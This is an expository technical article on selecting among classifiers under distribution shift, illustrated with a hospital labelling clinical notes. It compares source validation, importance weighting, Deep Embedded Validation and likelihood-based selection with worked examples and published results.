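For two classifiers 3 points apart that disagree on 10% of cases, the paired standard error is about 4.5 points with 50 labelled notes and 0.45 points with 5,000 labelled newspaper examples. The break-even bias is about 4.4 points. Collecting more newspaper labels would hardly change this figure, because almost all of it comes from the noise in the 50 notes. With 200 labelled notes, the break-even bias falls to 2.2 points.

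The hospital needs the sign of the gap more than its size, and here the direction of the bias matters. A bias in favour of the better candidate makes the source sample more likely to give the right choice. If the bias works against the better candidate, the two samples are equally reliable under the normal approximation when

$$|b|=\Delta\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{n_T}{n_S}}\right),$$

which is $0.9\Delta$ for 50 and 5,000 labels. So for a gap of 3 points, the 50 notes become the better guide once the shift takes 2.7 points off the better candidate's lead. At 4 points, the source sample still has the lower mean squared error, but it leads the hospital to the worse classifier 99% of the time. The 50 notes do so 25% of the time.

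In the table above, the bias is 10.5 points. Using the 5,000 articles, the hospital would choose A almost every time. If A and B disagree on 20% of the notes, a sample of 50 labelled notes would favour B about 87% of the time.

### Accuracy on the line

Source labels alone cannot show how large $b$ is, but researchers have measured how source and target accuracy relate on benchmarks with labels for both. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports strong correlations between the two on variants of the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite images and on wildlife photographs, across model designs, settings, training set sizes and training times. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) notes that several earlier benchmarks had shown the same linear relation. But *Accuracy on the Line* also reports weaker correlations, including on some artificial corruptions of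 CIFAR-10 and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images.

A strong correlation between source and target accuracy over a wide range of models may be of little use for choosing among the best ones. Suppose source accuracies are spread evenly over 50 points, and target accuracy follows them with a scatter of 2 points around the line. The correlation is 0.99. Among candidates within 3 points of one another on the source domain, the same scatter reduces the correlation to 0.40. Source validation would reliably exclude the poor candidates but be much less useful for choosing among the good ones.

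The correlation can also be negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy labels combined with nuisance features can be enough to make models with higher source accuracy do worse on the target. For a linear classifier, they proved a lower bound on the target error and identified which noise and nuisance features make it large. Shortcuts in the data can also make the correlation negative, because they overshadow the more complex features that carry the real signal. Kay and colleagues conclude from results on both sides that a validation set from another distribution is not reliable in general.

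*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tests how much of the improvement from tuning on source data remains as the shift grows. The models predict a quantity, such as the strength of concrete, with an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The researchers tuned eight methods on seven data sets with five random seeds each, using only source data. For each of the 280 combinations, they compared the improvement over default settings on source validation data with the improvement on test data. The score penalised wide intervals and intervals that missed the true value.

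| Test data | Rank correlation of the improvements | Tuned version beat the default |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the source | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift, source and target overlap | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift, such as concrete older than any in training | 0.04 | 49% |

The correlation with source validation was modest even without a shift, so it could not fall far. Seven data sets are also few, and repeated seeds do not add new domains. Still, a hard shift removed almost all of the correlation, and individual results changed greatly in both directions, which the average does not show. For one method, the same change of setting made the score 419% worse on ship turbine data and 60% better on building heating data.

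One of the data sets shows that methods can perform similarly on labelled data from an earlier period but differ widely on later data. Lawal and colleagues trained models on readings from an air-quality sensor up to the end of November 2004 and applied them to the following winter. On held-out readings from before December, the intervals of all four methods they followed contained the true value 93% to 97% of the time. From December to March, the monthly figures were 69% to 74% for one method and 86% to 93% for another.

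A convenient sample can mislead even when it comes from the same period as the target data. On turbofan engine data, Lawal and colleagues calibrated intervals on readings from engines that also appeared in the training data. Those readings were easier to predict than readings from new engines, and coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 points lower than when the intervals were calibrated on separate engines. The hospital should likewise exclude from the validation sample any patient whose notes were used to train a classifier.

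### Holding out whole domains

With labels from several domains, one can test how well a choice carries over to a domain not used in training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three ways of choosing settings for domain generalisation, in which a model learns from several labelled domains and must then work on another without having seen any data from it.

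Training-domain validation holds out part of each training domain and pools these parts into one validation set. It assumes that the target resembles the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a model on all but one of the training domains, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain. The configuration with the best average score is then retrained on all the training domains. This assumes that the training domains and the target are drawn from the same distribution of domains. Test-domain validation uses labels from the target itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each algorithm 20 queries under this protocol and called it an oracle method, unsuitable for a valid benchmark.

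Suppose the hospital has labelled newspaper articles, police reports and insurance letters. Leave-one-domain-out validation would train three models for every configuration and average their scores on the held-out domains. That average would be based on a sample of only three domains, however many texts each contained. The method also selects a training configuration, whereas the hospital is choosing among finished models. The closest equivalent for finished models is to score them on several labelled domains that none of them was trained on.

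Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite with seven image data sets and nine algorithms, to compare the algorithms under the same conditions. Earlier papers had often omitted how their settings were chosen. For DomainBed, they drew 20 random configurations per algorithm and test domain, repeated the study three times, and trained 45,900 networks.

With this tuning, ordinary training on the pooled data matched or exceeded the specialised algorithms. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best published method. Larger networks may explain part of this, since most earlier work on PACS used smaller ones. But in the published version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) reported that no algorithm in the suite beat ordinary training by more than one point under the same conditions. A follow-up, *Finding Lost Domain Generalization*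 (2022), argued that the algorithms differed mainly in the complexity of the models they produced, and that the selection strategy mattered at least as much as the method of controlling complexity.

### Weighting source cases to resemble the target

Importance weighting uses unlabelled target inputs to correct the source score. The accuracy of a classifier $h$ on the target domain is

$$A=\sum_{x,y}p_T(x)\,p_T(y\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)=y].$$

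Under covariate shift, $p_T(y\mid x)=p_S(y\mid x)$, so the source relation can replace the target relation. Multiplying and dividing by $p_S(x)$ then gives

$$A=\sum_{x,y}p_S(x)\,p_S(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)=y].$$

The fraction is the density ratio $w(x)$. This step requires every input that can occur in the target domain to have some probability in the source domain. The right-hand side is now an average over the source distribution, which the hospital can estimate from $n$ labelled source cases:

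$$\hat{A}_w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

In the first example, fragments are eight times as common in the notes as in the articles, so each fragment gets a weight of 8 and each text in full sentences gets a weight of $0.2/0.9\approx0.22$. The weighted scores average 75% for A and 82% for B, which restores the correct ranking of B above A.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) proved this for cross-validation in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*. When each case is left out in turn, the weighted error equals, on average, the target error of a model trained on $n-1$ cases. The proof holds for any loss function, model or training method, provided the density ratio is known. They also gave a version for label shift, with $p_T(y)/p_S(y)$ as the weight. To use it, the hospital would need to know how common injuries are in its notes.

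In practice the density ratio is unknown. In their experiments on brain signals, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted one normal distribution to the source inputs and another to the target inputs, and divided the two. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, called the estimation of two separate densities naive and estimated the ratio directly. Another direct method trains a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If it learned from $n_S$ source and $m$ target inputs, and gives an input the probability $c(x)$ of coming from the target, Bayes' rule yields

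$$w(x)=\frac{n_S}{m}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

Weighting worked well in simulation. Sugiyama and colleagues chose among 11 settings of a regression model that had to extrapolate beyond most of its training data. The average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation, 0.077 with weighted cross-validation and 0.069 with the best setting in each run. On 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, the weighted version did better than the ordinary one on three sets and equally well on the other eleven. Each of the three gains was 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, or fewer than two of the 112 test trials.

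### How a few large weights ruin the estimate

An unbiased estimate can still lead to a poor choice if its variance is high, as Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge. A common measure of the problem is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

The effective sample size approximates the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. With weights of 8 on 500 fragments and 0.22 on the other 4,500 articles, the 5,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 776, which is much smaller than 5,000 but still far larger than the 50 notes.

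Now suppose only five of the 5,000 articles are fragments. Each gets a weight of 800, and the effective sample size is about 8. An error on one of the five changes a classifier's score by 16 points. The 50 labelled notes would be a better basis for the choice even if the covariate shift assumption held exactly.

Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, showed that the distribution of the weighted estimate can also be skewed in small samples. With 500 articles and one fragment per thousand, about 61% of samples contain no fragment, so their weighted scores depend entirely on full sentences. A sample with one fragment can give a classifier a weighted accuracy of about 180%. These errors cancel on average over many samples, but the hospital has only one.

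The hospital could flatten its validation weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, as Sugiyama and colleagues did with their training weights. Taking the square root would raise the effective sample size in the five-fragment example from 8 to about 1,130. But the fragments would then carry 6% of the total weight instead of 80%, so the ranking would again mostly reflect performance on full sentences.

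Lawal and colleagues measured effective sample sizes on real data, though they used the weights to adjust prediction intervals, not to select models. For a power plant, 600 cases had an effective sample size of 593 without a shift, 172 under a soft shift and 46 when the target contained only the hottest hours. Better estimates of the density ratio would not necessarily have increased the effective sample size. On the concrete data, where they could calculate the exact ratio for the soft shift, the exact weights gave an effective sample size of 28, compared with 38 for the estimated weights.

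### Deep Embedded Validation

*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You et al., 2019) calculates the weights from each candidate's features instead of the raw inputs, to reduce this variance. Features are the numbers a neural network computes from an input before its final output. Domain adaptation methods often train a network to make its features similar in both domains, so the density ratio for features should be less extreme.

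For losses between 0 and 1, the variance of a single weighted loss is at most $E_S[w^2]-R^2$, where $R$ is the target error. This is a special case of the bound that You et al. use. When the weights average 1, $E_S[w^2]$ is approximately $n/n_{\text{eff}}$, so bringing the domains closer in feature space lowers the bound and raises the effective sample size.

Their method, Deep Embedded Validation, follows these steps for each candidate:

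1. Compute the candidate's features for the source training cases, the source validation cases and the unlabelled target cases.
2. Train a small classifier to distinguish the training features from the target features, and use it to calculate a weight $w_i$ for each validation case.
3. Multiply each validation loss $\ell_i$ by its weight to get $L_i=w_i\ell_i$.
4. Correct the average for chance variation in the weights and use the result as the candidate's estimated target error.

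The correction in the last step is a control variate. The true average weight is 1, so an average above 1 means that the sample happens to contain too many heavily weighted cases, which usually makes the weighted error too high as well. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat{R}=\bar{L}+\eta(\bar{w}-1),\qquad \eta=-\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}(L,w)}{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(w)}.$$

*Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) had already added a control variate to ordinary importance weighting and found that the modified version selected better settings.

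You et al. tested the method on VisDA, where networks learn from computer-generated images and must classify real ones. The candidates all used the same adaptation method with different settings.

| Selection method | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting on general-purpose features | 54.7% |
| Source validation | 66.4% |
| Deep Embedded Validation without the control variate | 70.2% |
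| Deep Embedded Validation | 72.4% |
| Target labels | 72.6% |

Ordinary importance weighting chose a model almost 12 points worse than the one source validation chose, which fits the argument about unstable weights. Deep Embedded Validation had almost no regret. Its average result was also within half a point of selection using target labels, both for a set of office objects and for three sets of digits.

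Using features, however, requires the labels to depend on the features in the same way in both domains, and this can fail even if $p(y\mid x)$ is the same. Suppose classifier A's features do not distinguish fragments from full sentences. The domains then look identical, every weight is 1, and A's estimated accuracy is its source accuracy of 92.5% instead of the 75% it would achieve on the notes. The method can therefore favour a candidate because its features do not reflect the shift.

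Later results were less favourable. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) applied source validation, importance weighting and Deep Embedded Validation to neural networks that approximate industrial simulations in four tasks: hot rolling of metal, sheet metal forming, electric motor design and heatsink design. Across 1,508 trained models, no selection method was consistently best. For each of 13 pairings of task and network design, the paper reported the combination of adaptation and selection methods that gave the lowest target error. The selection method was source validation in six of these combinations, importance weighting in four and Deep Embedded Validation in three.

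On hot rolling, Deep Embedded Validation gave a higher error than both source validation and importance weighting in 11 of 12 combinations of network and adaptation method. In one combination, the average target error was 0.885 with Deep Embedded Validation, 0.555 with source validation and 0.509 with importance weighting, compared with 0.195 with selection on target labels and 0.262 for a network without adaptation. The results of the three label-free methods varied too much across four runs to rank them reliably, but on average all three were worse than not adapting.

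The simulations follow the same physics in both domains, so the relation between input and output does not change. But Setinek and colleagues split the source and target domains at a value of one input parameter, with no overlap. The density ratio is therefore undefined for the target inputs, and any weights from a classifier that separates the domains have no basis in the source data.

### Why weighting cannot repair concept shift

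The derivation of importance weighting began by replacing $p_T(y\mid x)$ with $p_S(y\mid x)$. These differ under concept shift, and no function of $x$ alone can measure the difference. Deep Embedded Validation makes the same replacement for features, so it has the same limitation.

In the example of the old injuries, if the texts have the same distribution in both domains, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is the full 5,000. The weighted score still puts A 10 points ahead when it is really 10 points behind. A low effective sample size suggests that the domains barely overlap, but a high one isn't evidence that the labels mean the same thing in both. In the engine data of Lawal and colleagues, the effective sample size was 344 without a shift and 367 when the target engines had a fault that the source engines never had.

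Labels from the target do reveal this kind of change. If 10% of the hospital's notes mention an old injury, a random sample of 50 contains about five such notes and has a 0.5% chance of containing none.

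## Selecting by likelihood on target inputs

Likelihood selection needs no labels from either domain, but every candidate must assign a probability to text. We therefore now assume that the hospital's dozen classifiers are generative.

### Carrying out the comparison

The hospital first sets aside notes that no candidate was trained on, because a model usually gives a higher probability to a note from its training data than to a new note of the same kind. If some of the classifiers had extra training on 15,000 of the unlabelled notes, only the other 5,000 allow a fair comparison. The same problem arises when models trained on the public web are tested on public text, so the safest test texts are those written after the developers collected the training data.

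Each candidate then computes $\log p_k(x_j)$ for every held-out note. A single probability of zero would make the average minus infinity, however well the candidate predicts everything else. Neural language models rarely produce exact zeros, but an unsmoothed model built from word counts gives a probability of zero to any word missing from its training text, such as "hx", the clinical abbreviation for "history". Smoothing removes the zeros by moving some probability to unseen words. The simplest version mixes the model with a uniform distribution over a vocabulary of $V$ words:

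$$\tilde p_k(w)=(1-\lambda)\,p_k(w)+\frac{\lambda}{V}.$$

With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, each unseen word lowers the log-likelihood by 14.9 nats at $\lambda=0.01$ and 17.2 nats at $\lambda=0.001$. The choice of $\lambda$ can therefore determine the ranking when many more words are unseen for some candidates than for others. The hospital should tune $\lambda$ in the same way for every candidate, on a separate batch of unlabelled notes.

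Some models replace every unfamiliar word with one "unknown" symbol. The probability of that symbol covers all unfamiliar words together, so it is much higher than the probability of a single word such as "hx". This makes a candidate with a small vocabulary look better than it is. Multiplying the symbol's probability by the probability of the word's spelling, from a simple letter-by-letter model, corrects this.

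The hospital adds up each candidate's log-probabilities and, if the tokenisers differ, converts the total to bits per byte. If it has to split long notes, it should split them at the same places for every candidate, because a model predicts words better when given more of the preceding text.

The last step is an error bar on the difference between two candidates. Let $r_j=\log p_a(x_j)-\log p_b(x_j)$ be the difference on one note, $\bar r$ its average over $m$ notes and $s_r$ its standard deviation. White, Khudanpur and Wolfe (2009), in *Likelihood-Based Semi-Supervised Model Selection with Applications to Speech Processing*, describe a test by the economist Quang Vuong that uses

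$$z=\frac{\bar r}{s_r/\sqrt{m}}.$$

If the two models fit the target equally well, and neither is a special case of the other, $z$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. Suppose candidate A leads by an average of 3 nats per note, and the difference varies between notes with a standard deviation of 60 nats. With 5,000 notes, $z$ is 3.5, but with 500 it is 1.1. As with labelled samples, notes about the same patient are not independent, so the hospital should average the differences within each patient before computing $z$.

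A few corrupted or very unusual notes can dominate $\bar r$. The sign test limits their influence by counting the notes to which A gives the higher probability and comparing that count with what a fair coin would produce. White and colleagues calculate that when the differences are normally distributed, the sign test is 64% as efficient as a test of the mean, so it needs about 1.6 times as many cases. When the differences follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, it needs half as many. But the sign test ignores the size of the differences, so a candidate that predicts 60% of the notes slightly better and the rest much worse will win the sign test and lose on average log-likelihood.

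### What the average log-likelihood measures

For a candidate $p_k$, the expected negative log-likelihood on target inputs splits into two terms when we add and subtract $\log p_T(x)$:

$$E_{p_T}\big[-\log p_k(x)\big]=\underbrace{E_{p_T}\big[-\log p_T(x)\big]}_{H(p_T)}+\underbrace{E_{p_T}\left[\log\frac{p_T(x)}{p_k(x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_k)}.$$

The first term is the entropy of the target inputs, which measures how unpredictable clinical notes are even for a perfect model and is the same for every candidate. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target to the model, which is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With enough notes, likelihood selection therefore finds the candidate whose input distribution is closest to the target in KL divergence.

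In the earlier example, 80% of clinical notes are fragments and 20% are full sentences. If we ignore everything else about the text, a model that gives fragments a probability of 10% has an expected negative log-likelihood of 1.86 nats, and one that gives them 60% has 0.59. The target's entropy is 0.50 nats, so the models' divergences from the target are 1.36 and 0.09. The hospital does not know the entropy, so it can measure the gap of 1.27 between the models but not how far either is from the target. The model with the higher likelihood may therefore still fit the target poorly.

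KL divergence is also asymmetric. It penalises a model heavily for giving low probability to texts that are common in the target, but much less for giving probability to other texts. Suppose a general model puts 99% of its probability on newspapers, novels and computer code, and distributes the remaining 1% exactly as the hospital's notes are distributed. Its divergence is at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats per note, which is less than 0.01 bits per byte on a 1,000-byte note. A broad model can therefore score about as well on likelihood as a specialised one.

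### When the closest model of the inputs is also the best classifier

For inputs and labels together, the divergence from the target is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x,y)\,\|\,p_k(x,y)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_k(x)\big)+E_{p_T(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_k(y\mid x)\big).$$

Likelihood selection minimises the first term on the right, but a candidate's decisions depend on the probabilities in the second. Neither term can be negative, so a candidate with a poor input likelihood cannot be close to the target overall, though it may still classify well. Selecting by likelihood picks the best classifier if candidates in the pool with a smaller first term also tend to have a smaller second term, and if a smaller second term means fewer errors.

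This is more likely when the same parameters determine both $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$. Naive Bayes, for example, calculates both from one set of word frequencies for each class, so wrong frequencies for injury notes affect both. If a system instead joins a language model to a separately trained classifier, the hospital could replace the classifier with a worse one without changing the input likelihood.

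The candidates should also be close to correctly specified. If one of them matches the target distribution of inputs and labels exactly, no other candidate can have a higher expected likelihood or a higher accuracy. If all of them are misspecified, the one with the highest likelihood may not be the most accurate.

The label must also help generate the input, because otherwise the distribution of inputs may contain no information about the labels.

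### A case where likelihood finds the boundary

Suppose a single number measures how much injury vocabulary a note contains. It is normally distributed with a mean of 2 among notes that do not report an injury and a mean of 6 among notes that do. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 and the two kinds of note are equally common, so the best boundary is halfway between the means, at 4.

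Three generative classifiers have the right shape, two equally common normal clusters 4 points apart, but they learned different positions from different newspapers:

| Classifier | Cluster centres | Boundary | Accuracy | KL divergence per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 6 | 4 | 97.7% | 0 |
| B | 3 and 7 | 5 | 92.0% | 0.34 nats |
| C | 4 and 8 | 6 | 75.0% | 1.19 nats |

Likelihood ranks the classifiers correctly using few notes. The difference in log-probability between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.84 nats per note, so selecting by likelihood on 50 unlabelled notes picks A about 99.8% of the time, compared with about 93% for selecting by accuracy on 50 labelled notes. Accuracy can distinguish A from B only on the 8% of notes where they disagree, whereas every unlabelled note helps to locate the clusters. This advantage depends on the candidates modelling the clusters with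 the right shape.

Likelihood cannot determine which label belongs to which cluster. A copy of A with its two labels swapped has the same $p(x)$ and an accuracy of 2.3%. Classifiers trained on labelled newspapers normally have the labels the right way round, but a model that found its clusters without labels may not. The hospital can choose between the two assignments by labelling $l$ notes and checking which assignment makes those labels more probable. The chance of choosing the wrong one is $\Phi(-2\sqrt{l})$, which is 2.3% with one label and 0.03% with three.

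### What labelled and unlabelled samples are each worth

Castelli and Cover studied this division of work in 1996. In their setting, the learner knows the distribution of inputs in each of two classes, but does not know which distribution belongs to which class or how common each class is. As Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, state the result, $u$ unlabelled and $l$ labelled examples give an error rate above the best possible one by

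$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{u}\right)+e^{-Dl+o(l)},\qquad D=-\ln\left(2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\int\sqrt{p_1(x)\,p_2(x)}\,dx\right),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two distributions, $\eta$ is the share of cases in one class, and $u$ grows much faster than $l$. The integral measures how much the classes overlap. In the injury example $D$ is 2, so each further label divides the second term by about 7.4, while doubling the number of unlabelled notes only halves the bound on the first. This is the sense in which labels are exponentially more valuable. But their value here lies in naming the two regions, which takes only a few of them.

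A learner that also has to find the cluster centres needs many more unlabelled examples. Sinha and Belkin cite a theorem by Ratsaby and Venkatesh for two equally common normal clusters with unit variance in $d$ dimensions. With $u$ unlabelled and $l$ labelled examples, the excess error is $O(d/u^{1/3})+O(e^{-l})$, so halving the first term of this bound takes eight times as many unlabelled examples.

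Sinha and Belkin extended these results to models that are only approximately right. Let $\varepsilon$ be the gap between the true class distributions and the best-fitting ones in the model family. The first few labels still reduce the error exponentially fast, but only to within about $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible error. More labels can reduce it further, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{l}$, if the learner uses them to fit a more flexible boundary. More unlabelled examples do not help once the learner has found the best-fitting model to within about $\varepsilon$. Likewise, the hospital should not expect 200,000 unlabelled notes to correct errors that 20,000 cannot.

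All of these theorems are about fitting a model, but the hospital is choosing from a fixed pool. *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (2019) criticises proofs that assume the learner knows $p(x)$ exactly, including one by Castelli and Cover from 1995. The objection matters less for a dozen fixed candidates, because the hospital only needs enough notes to rank them, and the error bar shows whether it has enough. However, a fixed pool may contain no candidate with the right boundary, and likelihood selection cannot create one.

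Later work shows that the value of unlabelled data depends on how well separated the classes are. *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (2019) calculates the best achievable accuracy for a mixture of normal clusters in many dimensions. When the clusters are well separated, learning from unlabelled data alone does roughly as well as learning from both labelled and unlabelled data. In *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023) proved that, for mixtures of two normal clusters, no method that combines the two kinds of data can make the error fall faster as data are added than the better of the two used alone. This does not rule out constant-factor improvements, and in their experiments on real data, combined methods outperformed both alternatives.

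### Whether the label causes the input

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) explains when the inputs can provide any information about the labels. It assumes that the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns it into an effect.

If the input causes the label, $p(x)$ is the distribution of the cause and $p(y\mid x)$ is the mechanism, so under the assumption $p(x)$ contains no information about $p(y\mid x)$. If the label causes the input, the mechanism is $p(x\mid y)$. Both $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ then depend on $p(y)$ and $p(x\mid y)$, so one generally contains information about the other.

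Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwriting, where the intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7. In the hospital, an injury happens and a clinician then writes about it, so unlabelled notes may show two clusters. If the hospital instead wanted to predict which notes a billing clerk will send back for correction, the clerk would decide after reading the text, so the hospital could not learn the clerk's rule from even a perfect model of how clinicians write.

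Schölkopf and colleagues checked this prediction against three published comparisons of training with and without unlabelled data. They classified the data sets by causal direction themselves, grouping those where the label causes the input with those where a hidden common cause affects both. Unlabelled data helped on several data sets in this group. It did not significantly help where the input causes the label, which was the case for one of the eight data sets in the first comparison and three of the 26 in the second.

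The third comparison covered regression methods. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven data sets in which the target variable caused some of the inputs ($p=0.0156$, the lowest value a two-sided signed-rank test can give with seven cases). It brought little improvement on nine data sets in which the inputs caused the target variable ($p=0.65$). There were few data sets, their classification was subjective, and a non-significant result on nine of them does not rule out a benefit. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language processing.

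A favourable causal direction makes it possible, but not certain, that the inputs are informative about the labels. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) states that $p(x)$ "may" share information with $p(y\mid x)$ when the label is the cause, and provably does in some cases. Likelihood can still work as a selection criterion when the direction is unfavourable. Candidates trained on more or better text may both model the inputs better and predict the labels better, in which case likelihood would favour the better classifiers even if the target's $p(x)$ contained no information about its labels.

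### Choosing word pronunciations

White and colleagues tested a method similar to likelihood selection in speech recognition. A recogniser needs a list of speech sounds for every word in its vocabulary, and automatic systems often produce different pronunciations for unfamiliar words. The researchers took one pronunciation from each of two such systems for 500 words from English broadcast news, including names such as Putin and Villanova. They excluded all recordings containing these words from the recogniser's acoustic training data.

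To choose a pronunciation without labels, they ran the recogniser on an hour of speech with each pronunciation, or 1,000 hours in total. Each version produced a transcript and a probability of the audio given that transcript. They chose the pronunciation that gave the higher probability on more than half of the recordings. This is the sign test described above, but the score uses a single transcript instead of summing over all possible ones, so it is not the full input likelihood. The comparison method calculated the probability of the audio given the correct human transcript and added up the differences.

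The table gives the results for the most accurate recogniser. The phone error rate measures how far the chosen pronunciations were from a hand-made dictionary, and the word error rate measures transcription errors on 100 hours of speech.

| Choice of pronunciation | Phone error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the dictionary | 11.5% | 17.4% |
| Likelihood with automatic transcripts | 13.9% | 17.3% |
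| Likelihood with human transcripts | 14.5% | 17.3% |
| Furthest from the dictionary | 27.2% | 17.8% |

A random choice between the two pronunciations would give an average phone error rate of about 19.4%. Likelihood with automatic transcripts closed about 70% of the gap between this and the best choice, compared with about 62% for human transcripts. A choice was possible for 449 words, and the recogniser found too few instances of the other 51. The two methods agreed on 392 of the 449, so the difference between them comes from 57 words. With two less accurate recognisers, a choice was possible for fewer words, but the automatic method again had a slightly lower phone error rate. The word error rates are less informative, since even the worst choices raised them by only half a point.

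These results show that automatic transcripts can replace human ones when likelihood is the score. They do not compare likelihood with accuracy on a labelled sample, because both methods chose by likelihood. The test also involved no deliberate change of domain beyond the new words.

### Choosing prompts by perplexity

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, used perplexity to choose a prompt for a fixed model. Their method, Perplection, classifies a text by adding a short template with a missing word, such as "[very/not] pleased", and asking a masked language model which word fits. It works as follows:

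1. Add each template to the text, once with each possible label word.
2. Compute the perplexity of each version and average the results for each template.
3. Choose the template with the lowest average, hide the label word, and let the model predict it.

The choice is made afresh for every text. Since the models were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, the perplexity came from a pseudo-likelihood.

On eight Chinese classification data sets with hand-written templates, Perplection beat a random assignment of templates in 15 of 16 comparisons. The average gain was 9.3 points with RoBERTa and 4.3 points with BERT. With automatically generated templates, it beat random assignment in only 11 of 16, and Lu and colleagues suggest that these templates were too similar for perplexity to distinguish. On three English data sets, the average gain was below 2 points for both models.

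Perplexity was better at avoiding poor templates than at finding the best one. On four of the Chinese data sets, all customer reviews or social media comments, the method chose the second-best of seven templates about 60% of the time, the best about 10% of the time, and almost never either of the two worst. Perplexity also favoured longer texts, so the researchers had to write templates of similar length. This problem does not arise when different models score the same text.

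NSP-BERT, a rival method that used labelled data to choose its templates, was more accurate than Perplection on all eight Chinese data sets, by 0.1 to 22.9 points. It also prompts the model differently, so the gap does not measure the value of the labels alone. Because Perplection compares prompts for one model, it gives only indirect evidence about choosing between models.

### Weighting language models by their likelihood

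Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, applied likelihood to a pool of whole language models. They trained a separate expert for each kind of text, such as legal documents or scientific papers, and used Bayes' rule to calculate how relevant each expert was to a new text:

$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{\pi_k\,p_k(x)}{\sum_{i}\pi_i\,p_i(x)},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the expert's weight before reading the text. Keeping only the expert with the highest $P(k\mid x)$ is likelihood selection if all the prior weights are equal. Otherwise the experts can all contribute, either by averaging their predictions or by averaging their parameters into one model.

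On a single long text, the weights quickly become extreme. An expert that does better by only 0.01 nats per token is favoured by about 28,000 to 1 after 1,024 tokens. Li and colleagues therefore estimated the prior weights by taking a weighted average over 100 sequences of that length from the new domain, and then kept the prior weights fixed.

They first trained eight experts and compared several ways of using them with a general model trained on the same computing budget. At 1.3 billion parameters per model, the average perplexities on new text from the eight training domains were:

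| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Equal average of the experts' parameters | 18.0 |
| One general model | 14.2 |
| The single most probable expert | 13.8 |
| Parameters averaged by probability | 13.4 |
| Predictions averaged by probability | 13.0 |

Selecting one expert improved on the general model by a third as much as averaging predictions did, so a hospital that can run several models may do better by combining them than by choosing one. But these domains were an easy test, since each had an expert trained on text from the same source.

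Using 64 experts, Li and colleagues also calculated the weights for domains that had no expert of their own. For film reviews from the website IMDB, the expert on film and television reviews received a weight of 0.66. For legal contracts, an expert trained on general web pages received 0.30 and the legal expert received 0.21. Someone choosing by subject would probably have picked the legal expert. That choice could still have been right for some tasks, because Li and colleagues measured perplexity, not accuracy on a task such as classifying contracts.

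## How likelihood selects the wrong model

The candidate model that gives the hospital's notes the highest probability can still label them badly. This can happen in several ways, and collecting more unlabelled notes prevents none of them. Most leave signs the hospital can look for, in some cases before it buys any labels.

### Swapped labels

Swapping the two labels of a generative classifier, as in the two-cluster example, leaves $p(x)$ unchanged for every note but reduces an accuracy of 90% to 10%. No number of unlabelled notes can therefore show which version is more accurate.

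*Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning* (Liang and Klein, 2008) treats this as a case of identifiability error, in which different models define the same distribution over inputs. One of their models, a hidden Markov model, assigns each word a hidden state that stands for a part of speech. With 45 states, the states can be named in about $10^{56}$ ways, all with the same likelihood. To measure accuracy, they matched the states to human-assigned tags in the way that gave the best score, so their accuracy figures use some information from labels.

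A model's labels can change in other ways without changing its likelihood. If the true process has $K$ hidden states, a model with $K+1$ states can split one of them in two and still give every sentence the same probability. A grammar fitted to data from a hidden Markov model can have all its trees branch left or all branch right, and the likelihood is the same either way.

Likelihood may select the wrong model when two candidates give almost the same log-likelihood to every note but disagree on many labels. The hospital can measure both the likelihoods and the disagreement without labelled notes. If the two candidates differ only in having the classes completely swapped, a few labelled notes are enough to show which candidate has them the right way round.

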